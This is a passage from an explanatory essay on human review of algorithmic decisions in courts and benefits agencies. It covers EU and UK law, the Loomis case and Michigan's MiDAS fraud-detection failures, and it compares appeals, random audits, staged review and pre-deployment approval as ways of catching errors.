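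The Tameside duty is weaker than the equality duty, though. Courts generally let officials decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiry sufficient. A short briefing on the tool's accuracy might therefore satisfy a court. Someone also has to bring a claim, usually within three months, and the person affected may not know that the official used an AI tool.

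### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits, some police assessments of whether a person will offend, and helping judges research and apply the law.

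Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand what it can and cannot do and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system. The article also requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since warnings about discrimination did little to protect the professionals in the European hiring and lending experiment.

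Article 26 also requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A benefits office that told its caseworkers never to depart from a score would therefore break the Act, even if the software had an override button.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses described above, but an amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, people in the EU who receive automated decisions must rely mainly on data protection law and national public law.

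### How the rules compare

| | Power to change the result | Information for the reviewer | Competence | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | Judge keeps full discretion | Written warnings about COMPAS | Not covered | Judge's reasons at sentencing |
| GDPR Article 22, with its guidelines | Reviewer can change the decision | All the relevant data | Enough to change the decision | How far people are involved, and at what stage |
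| Passenger screening judgment | Human review takes priority | Objective criteria for reviewing matches | Not covered | Documentation of all processing |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Implied by "meaningful" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Act | Overseer can override or stop the system | The system's abilities and limits | Competence and training | Automatic logs |

Nearly all of these rules give the reviewer power over the result, which is the easiest requirement to write down, but none sets a minimum time for review. An official who must review 100 files in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, and could have every power in the table but no time to look up a missing record. The AI Act's duty to support overseers might include giving them enough time, but it doesn't mention time.

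The rules are also inconsistent about requiring reasons. Loomis requires a judge to explain the sentence with reasons that don't depend on the score. Article 22 and the British rules give people ways to question a decision, but neither they nor Kentucky's bail law requires a reviewer who agrees with the machine to write down why.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) criticises Articles 22 and 14 for taking too simple a view of what a reviewer does. It distinguishes people who can only let a machine proceed or stop it, people who make one choice at the end, and people who work with it throughout. A route planner, for example, could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or ask about the driver's priorities as it plans.

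They think the most involved arrangement has the greatest potential for safety but makes responsibility harder to assign. If a caseworker keeps correcting the inputs and asking for new scores, it may be unclear whether the caseworker or the model caused a bad decision. They argue from what a person could contribute in each arrangement, and don't show that more involved reviewers make fewer errors in practice.

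Chiodo and colleagues also cite other researchers' four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must understand the system, have the power to intervene, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, and share the aims of the oversight. The laws deal mostly with understanding and power, but a judge may have both and still follow a recommendation because they want to avoid bad headlines.

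### Which job is the reviewer there to do?

The laws might be more precise about the time and competence reviewers need if they stated the review's purpose. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) note in *Humans in the Loop* that more than forty government policies in the United States require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. They argue that lawmakers often respond to a machine's weaknesses by adding a person, without asking how the two will work together.

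They list nine roles that a human might have. The human might correct mistakes, including bias and failures in unusual situations, keep the system working when something goes wrong, justify a decision, protect the dignity of the person affected, or be accountable for the result. The human might also slow the process down, help people deal with the system, stand in for human values, or be there simply because someone wants to keep a human in the job.

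These roles need different arrangements. If a bail hearing is meant to protect the shoplifter's dignity, he should be able to speak to the judge and hear the reasons for the decision. If it is meant to catch wrong inputs, a clerk with access to the full court records might do better than a judge with five minutes. If it is meant to hold the judge accountable, the judge needs enough time and authority to be fairly blamed for mistakes. Otherwise the judge may become what Chiodo and colleagues, using Madeleine Elish's term, call a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame while the faulty system stays in use.

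Of these rules, the passenger screening judgment is the clearest about the reviewer's job, which is to catch wrong matches and discrimination. Loomis gives the judge at least two jobs, allowing for circumstances that COMPAS misses and justifying the sentence. Under Article 14, oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which could describe almost any role on the list. Article 22 doesn't specify whether the reviewer should find errors, listen or take responsibility. A benefits office could therefore satisfy it with a reviewer who listens to claimants but never finds a mistake, or with one who checks files well but never meets a claimant.

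### Does anyone have to learn from the overrides?

None of these rules expressly requires an agency to count overrides, find out what caused them and change the model. The passenger screening judgment comes closest. The directive requires regular review of the screening criteria, and the court said this review should take account of experience to keep wrong matches to a minimum. If reviewers rejected 58 of the 60 matches that one criterion produced in a year, the unit would find it hard to justify keeping it unchanged.

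The AI Act will require something similar but less direct. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, and organisations using the systems must monitor them and report certain risks to the provider. The systems must also keep automatic logs, but an override may appear only in a caseworker's file, where the provider can't see it. Organisations using the systems have to keep the logs for only six months unless another law requires longer. The Dane County researchers used a year of outcomes. After a year, an agency that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted half of what it needed to check its overrides.

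In Loomis, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin said that jurisdictions using risk tools must be able to maintain them and monitor their accuracy. It did not require anyone to record how often judges disagreed with COMPAS, or why. The corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, but the court set up no way to check whether judges came close to that rate.

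Article 22 and its British replacement focus on the person who receives the decision. A benefits office could reverse the same mistake for every claimant who asked for a human, leave the model unchanged, and still provide the safeguards in Articles 22A to 22D. The Tameside duty might help, because an official who knew about the reversals and kept relying on the score without asking what was wrong would struggle to show that the inquiry was reasonable. But the official would have to know about the reversals, and Articles 22A to 22D don't require the staff who make them to tell the officials who use the score.

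## How does case-by-case review compare with other ways of catching errors?

Instead of having a person review every prediction, an agency can act on the model's predictions and wait for people to appeal, check a random sample, or re-examine only the decisions that look unusual. It can also test the whole system before using it on anyone. These methods catch different errors, and some show far more than others about how often the model is wrong.

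### Bringing in people only on appeal

Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose a system modelled on the courts, in which a machine makes the first decision and human experts step in only on appeal. Their examples are mostly medical, such as allocating organs for transplant. A reviewer on appeal could consider facts that are hard to put into numbers and apply moral or legal reasoning. Most decisions would still be quick and cheap.

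Appeals also draw on what people know about their own cases. *Machines Finding Injustice* (Laqueur and Copus, 2020) explains that fees and paperwork can discourage people with weak cases from appealing, although these barriers also discourage poor people. If this screening works at all, appealed decisions will be wrong more often than other decisions.

Suppose a benefits office refuses 10,000 claims, and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. 300 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and so do 200 of the others. If reviewers correct half of the wrong decisions they see and wrongly overturn 5% of the right ones, they correct 150 refusals and introduce 10 new errors, so 500 reviews remove 140 errors overall. If the same reviewers checked all 10,000 refusals, they would remove only 50 errors overall, as in the earlier break-even example. Reviewing appeals does much more good because 60% of the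 appealed refusals are wrong, compared with 10% of all refusals. But it misses the 700 wrongly refused claimants who never appeal.

In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, the law professor Aziz Huq objects that people with more money and education are more likely to appeal, so the remaining errors will fall mostly on everyone else. In the benefits example, suppose half of the claimants are better off and half are poorer, and the machine wrongly refuses 500 people in each group, or 10%. If 250 of those wrongly refused in the better-off group appeal but only 50 in the poorer group do, reviewers correct 125 errors in the first group and 25 in the second. The rate of wrongful refusals then falls to 7.5% for better-off claimants and 9.5% for poorer ones.

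Appeals also leave errors in people's favour uncorrected. Huq discusses the predicted grades that replaced school exams in Britain during the pandemic, which critics said favoured wealthier schools. If the critics were right, appeals would have let richer families challenge their children's low grades and keep the inflated ones.

Huq adds that human review of even a simple statistical tool tends to create more mistakes than it removes, citing research dating back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. The bail studies have more mixed results, and reviewers who add more mistakes than they remove when they review every case may still reduce mistakes when they review only appeals. The objection about who appeals is harder to answer, and an American benefits scandal shows how serious the problem can be.

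### How Michigan's MiDAS system accused people of fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed rules supplied by the agency. It therefore did not estimate anyone's chance of committing fraud, although Huq describes it as a predictive tool. MiDAS is still a good test of appeals, because the people accused would have found a statistical model's decisions just as hard to contest.

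MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they dealt with the agency online and 14 if they used the post. If they didn't reply in time, the rules treated them as having deliberately misled the agency. Some answers led to the same result, even if the claimant also said the mistake was not deliberate. The software could not assess intent, which separates fraud from an honest mistake.

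The agency then demanded the overpaid benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 an agency examiner opened a fraud case after her former employer said she had left voluntarily, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she did not answer. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 in benefits plus a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted that she had been deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer looking for benefits.

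The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires and notices to an address where she no longer lived. She accepted that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. The state took almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. She later settled with the agency, admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70.

Both women had a duty to keep up with the agency's messages. But people who have stopped claiming benefits have little reason to check for them, and the messages left out important information. The agency did not warn in the questionnaire that silence would lead to a finding of fraud. In its later notices, it did not explain why it thought a mistake was deliberate, or mention that people with a good reason could appeal late.

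Few people appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) counts 4,955 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that were resolved on appeal and 62,784 that the accused never appealed. Appeals reached about 7% of these findings. People who appealed could face a long wait, as a state audit found that the backlog of unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016).

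In principle, claimants could ask the agency to reconsider, go to an administrative law judge, ask that judge for a rehearing, appeal to a state commission, and finally go to court. A federal appeals court stressed these stages in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* when it ruled in 2023 that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims against them. The court held only that no earlier case had clearly made this kind of procedure unlawful, and did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

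### What Michigan found when it checked

According to a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, agency staff warned their director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. The director had the automatic findings switched off around August 2015. That November, the US Department of Labor formally concluded that the automatic findings broke federal rules. The state also settled a separate lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collections and recheck its earlier findings.

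| How the agency reached the finding | Unappealed findings rechecked | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, covers only the first cases that the state checked. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that rate, and Michigan Building Trades (2017) gives the counts as 20,965 of 22,427 cases. When the agency had finished its review, the error rate for findings made by computer was 85%.

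According to the agency, most of these reversals involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had often correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud, and the fraud finding brought the large penalty.

In other cases the overpayment itself was doubtful. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals of findings that involved staff. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged someone's wages over a quarter to decide what they earned in a given week, much as Robodebt did with annual income. The reviewers reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often didn't, so the review probably cleared some people who had committed fraud.

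The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator seems to favour human review, but Huq compares the 44% error rate in those cases to tossing a coin. The comparison is unfair to the investigators. Suppose that 85 of every 100 people the computer flags are innocent of fraud, and an investigator tosses a coin to decide whether to accuse each person. About 50 people will still be accused, and about 85% of them will be innocent. To bring that share down to 44%, investigators would have to clear more than 70 of the 85 innocent people.

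But the investigators may have received stronger cases. The agency did not refer cases at random, so we can't tell from the gap between 85% and 44% how much difference the investigators made. Their involvement could also be slight, since staff could decide a case with the same logic trees as the computer. An agency witness said an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the file showed the software moving her cases from one stage to the next within seconds, late in the evening or after midnight.

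Correcting the errors took years. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported about 44,000 reversed cases, with refunds of $20.8 million. Claimants also brought a class action in 2015 over the property the state had seized. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022) announced that the suit had been settled for a further $20 million. Because of an earlier court ruling, the settlement covered only people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded many of those accused in the system's first year and a half.

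A court gave the class action settlement final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The claimants' law firm, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, says in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* that more than 3,000 people were able to share the money. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer identified.

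### Why a random sample measures what appeals cannot

Michigan had some warning from appeals that its automated fraud findings were unreliable. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a state auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, and calls this a 92% error rate. That figure was a good reason to investigate, but it covered only the people who appealed. The agency later reversed 70% of the findings against people who hadn't appealed, a rate nobody could have worked out from the appeals.

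Two invented benefits offices show why. To keep the example simple, suppose that appeals and audits always reach the right answer.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims refused | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 (10%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Appeals | 500 | 500 |
| Successful appeals | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong refusals expected in a random sample of 400 | 40 | 120 |

Office B makes three times as many mistakes as office A, but their appeal records are identical. In office A, 30% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, while in office B only 10% do, perhaps because its letters are harder to understand. The success rate of appeals depends on both who appeals and how often the office is wrong, and the office can't separate the two effects from that rate alone.

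In a random sample, every refusal is equally likely to be selected, whether or not the claimant complains. The share of errors in the sample should therefore be close to the share in the whole office. With 400 cases, the margin of error is about three percentage points for office A and four and a half for office B, so an auditor could easily tell the two offices' error rates apart.

A much smaller sample would have been enough in Michigan. If 85% of the computer's findings were wrong, the agency would almost certainly have found more than 70 errors by rechecking 100 randomly chosen findings in the first few weeks. But staff would have needed to contact the claimants and employers, because applying the logic trees again would have repeated the mistakes.

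An outside body should choose the audit sample and check it, because an agency that brings in money through its mistakes may not look for them very hard. Michigan Public reported that a state fund that included fraud penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

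Random audits are poor at finding rare errors. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 400 has about a two-in-three chance of containing no errors. An auditor can partly solve this by taking more cases from groups where errors seem likely, then adjusting the estimated overall error rate for the uneven sampling. The sample also needs to include people the machine did not flag, or the auditor will find no false negatives.

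Audits are less informative for bail than for benefits. An investigator can often establish what a benefits claimant earned in a given month. In a bail case, an auditor can find a misread criminal record, but random sampling doesn't solve the selective labels problem, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

### Reducing review in stages

An agency can also begin by reviewing every decision and then review fewer as evidence builds up. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. For the next 400, the physician reviews prescriptions after they are issued, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

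The early stages protect patients while also measuring the AI's error rate. If the AI made a mistake with 3% of patients, it would have only about a 5% chance of getting through the first 100 without one. A first stage with no mistakes is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 3%, and no mistakes in the first 500 patients would lower that limit to about 0.6%. This assumes that the physician notices every mistake, but a physician who sees the AI's choice before making one may defer to it.

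The weekly sample costs much less than full review and can still detect drift. But an agency that copied this approach should make each reduction in review depend on the results so far. If the physician had to correct ten of the first 100 prescriptions, the agency should not reduce review just because it had reached the hundredth patient. Checking prescriptions also does not catch patients whom the AI wrongly turned away.

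This is easier to try with acne treatment than in court, because a patient can see whether the treatment is working and can stop using it, while a wrongly detained defendant can do neither. Benefit fraud is closer to the medical case because an investigator can check the facts. If Michigan had spoken to the first 100 claimants it flagged before accusing them, it would probably have found the problem before demanding money from anyone.

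### Using a model to find unusual human decisions

Laqueur and Copus propose reversing the usual roles, so that people make the decisions and a model selects which ones other people should review. They would train the model on a court's past decisions to predict how the court as a whole would decide a new case. If the model gives an asylum claim a 95% chance of success and the judge grants it, the decision has a "degree of error" of 0.05. If the judge refuses it, the score is 0.95, and the refusal goes near the top of the list for review. A claim with a 50% chance scores 0.5 either way, because the judges disagree about such cases.

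The model's inputs exclude anything that shouldn't affect the result, such as the judge's identity, the time of day and the weather. If the inputs included the judge's identity, the model might treat a harsh judge's refusal as normal. Without it, the model compares the refusal with what most of that judge's colleagues would have done.

Unlike waiting for appeals, this design can find decisions that are too lenient, and it doesn't depend on whether someone has the money or confidence to appeal. It also avoids the selective labels problem, because the court records a decision in every case even when it never sees an outcome. Courts could publish the model with little fear of people gaming it, since the most anyone could gain is a second look. And because people still make all the decisions, the model can learn from new ones as judges' views change, which reduces the danger that software will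 keep the law from changing.

The main weakness of Laqueur and Copus's method is that it defines an error as a decision that most of the court's judges would disagree with. The model can therefore identify a judge who differs from the majority, but not a mistake that most judges share.

In a separate study, Laqueur and Copus used a model that predicts arrests to examine decisions by New York's parole board. They estimate that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing arrests, either overall or for violent felonies, while also eliminating racial disparities in release. If they are right, most of the board's unnecessary refusals were typical decisions, so a model trained to find unusual ones would not have flagged them. It might also have flagged some of the board's better releases for review.

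A decision can also look strange because the judge knew something that the records left out. Missing or mistaken data explained all the puzzling Harris County bail decisions that Manchanda and colleagues checked. A review panel there might have spent much of its time finding that the magistrate had a reason, which would make the method more expensive but would be useful if it led the county to fix its records.

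*Machines Finding Injustice* relies on worked examples, so it doesn't show how often a panel would reverse the decisions at the top of the list. A University of California, Berkeley dissertation, *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*, applies the idea of pooled judgment to California parole hearings. A court could test the method at little expense by giving a panel a mixture of high-scoring and randomly chosen decisions, without saying which were which, and comparing how often it reversed each kind.

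### Making agencies prove that a tool works

All of these designs are meant to catch errors in individual decisions, although some also reveal a pattern. An alternative is to regulate the system as a whole. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Green argues that these policies rely on people for oversight that most of the research suggests they can't reliably provide. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty tools seem acceptable and let agencies and software companies shift the blame to junior staff.

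Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions. The agency would have to explain why the algorithm is suitable and give evidence that it improves people's decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification. An agency should not use a tool that is untrustworthy or violates basic rights, even if a person checks each result.

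MiDAS would have had trouble meeting Green's rule, because the agency would have had to show that a person who doesn't answer a questionnaire has probably committed fraud, and it had no such evidence. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommendations, and to require the examiner to get a manager's approval before departing from them. The agency would have had to test that arrangement too.

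Good evidence about a tool usually comes from using it. Researchers could evaluate human decisions with the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County only because a judge was using it in real cases, and even a randomised trial left important questions open. A strict version of Green's rule could therefore prevent the studies needed to satisfy it. An agency might get around this by running a small trial with a fixed end date, in which someone independently checks every harsh decision.

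Under the rule, a new tool must also meet a higher standard than the people it would assist. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges did worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate, yet nobody had required them to prove their accuracy first. Keeping a tool out therefore also harms people, including those whom judges jail unnecessarily in the meantime. A fair test would compare the tool and its reviewers with current practice, since neither can be perfect.

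Public review can also lead a city to reject a tool that works. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018, under pressure from residents. The city went back to human choices, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Public review still seems worth having for tools that can take away someone's liberty or income, but the public should be given results they can compare.

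Huq proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". Huq considers four arguments for a right to a human decision instead: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and harm to society. Huq argues that none of them justifies such a right in general.

Huq uses "well-calibrated" to mean more than a match between predicted and actual rates. The review Huq describes in *Psyche* would check whether the design produces too many errors and whether they fall mainly on vulnerable people. The designers would also have to justify their choices against the best technology available. Huq wants a compulsory audit or an ombudsman to enforce this, because individual complaints give a partial and distorted picture.

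Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but replies that justice for individuals requires human judgment when a decision involves ethical questions or depends on context. The case of the shoplifter who missed court because he was in hospital supports this argument. Even if an audit found that the risk tool performs well and treats every group fairly, his score would still be wrong. Huq could answer that every system makes some errors and that human reviewers add their own. That answer is reasonable when the reviewer would only be making another guess about risk, but not when the defendant has a hospital letter explaining his absence.

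Auditing a system and hearing an individual therefore can't replace each other, because an audit can find faults that nobody complains about and a hearing can bring out a fact that no audit would look for. Passing Green's test once also doesn't guarantee that a tool will stay safe. For example, a bail tool approved before a county introduces court reminders could be badly out of date a year later.

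### Should human review make a decision seem fairer?

Agencies may prefer human review to audits because the public can more easily understand its purpose. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions, and the researchers varied how thoroughly the judge reviewed the case. Giving a human the final say closed the gap in perceived fairness even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

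Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, that people saw joint human and AI decisions much as they saw human ones, and rated AI-only decisions as less fair. So the basic result does not seem to depend on one research team's materials.

It is sensible to prefer a decision with a person in it, because that person is answerable for the result and might notice if the case is very unusual. But a brief review provides much less of either benefit. A judge who spends a minute on a file can't take much responsibility for the result and is unlikely to find a missing hospital record. If the judge changes almost nothing, defendants get nearly the same results as they would from the machine alone, and there is little reason to think those results fairer.

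Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing", meaning that token oversight may make a faulty system look legitimate. Token oversight could also weaken the other safeguards, because people who believe a judge has already checked the machine's work may be less likely to appeal, and legislators may see less need for an audit. Green makes the same criticism of laws that require human oversight, and these experiments help explain why such laws remain attractive.

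The participants were judging decisions about other people. A defendant who has spoken to a judge and received a serious answer may have better grounds for feeling fairly treated, even if the result stays the same. But that is a reason to hold a proper hearing, which a quick approval in an office does not provide. An agency that wants credit for human review should publish how long reviewers spend on a case, how often they change the result, and the findings of a random audit of those changes.

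### The designs side by side

A benefits office could combine several of these designs at modest cost. It could test the tool on a few hundred cases before launch, let anyone who faces a penalty appeal before paying, and have outsiders recheck a random sample each month. Appeals would help explain particular mistakes, and the sample would show how common mistakes were. A bail court would need to rely more on hearings, because delay can keep people in jail longer and an audit can't show what detained defendants would have done if released.

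| Design | What it catches | Whom it misses | Main cost | What it teaches about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | Wrong inputs and missing facts, if the reviewer notices them | People whose reviewer defers to the machine or makes a new mistake | Staff time on every case | Where reviewers disagree with it, but not who is right |
| Review on appeal | Errors that people recognise and contest in time | People who don't know, can't appeal or give up, and anyone harmed by an error in someone else's favour | Low for the agency, but a burden on the person affected | Why it failed in particular cases, but not how often it fails |
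| Random audit | Common errors that investigators can verify | Most people outside the sample, and people affected by rare errors | A thorough check of each sampled case | Its error rate in each direction, where the truth can be found |
| Staged review | Common errors at the start, and drift later | People affected by rare errors once review is reduced | High at first, then much lower | Whether it is accurate enough to need less review |
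| Model that finds unusual human decisions | Decisions that most of a judge's colleagues would not make | People harmed by a mistake that most judges share | Building the model and running a review panel | Little about a risk tool's accuracy, though it can expose gaps in the records |
| Approval before use | Unsuitable tools and untested oversight | People affected by one-off errors or by later drift | Trials, and delay to useful tools | How well it is likely to work, before it affects many people |
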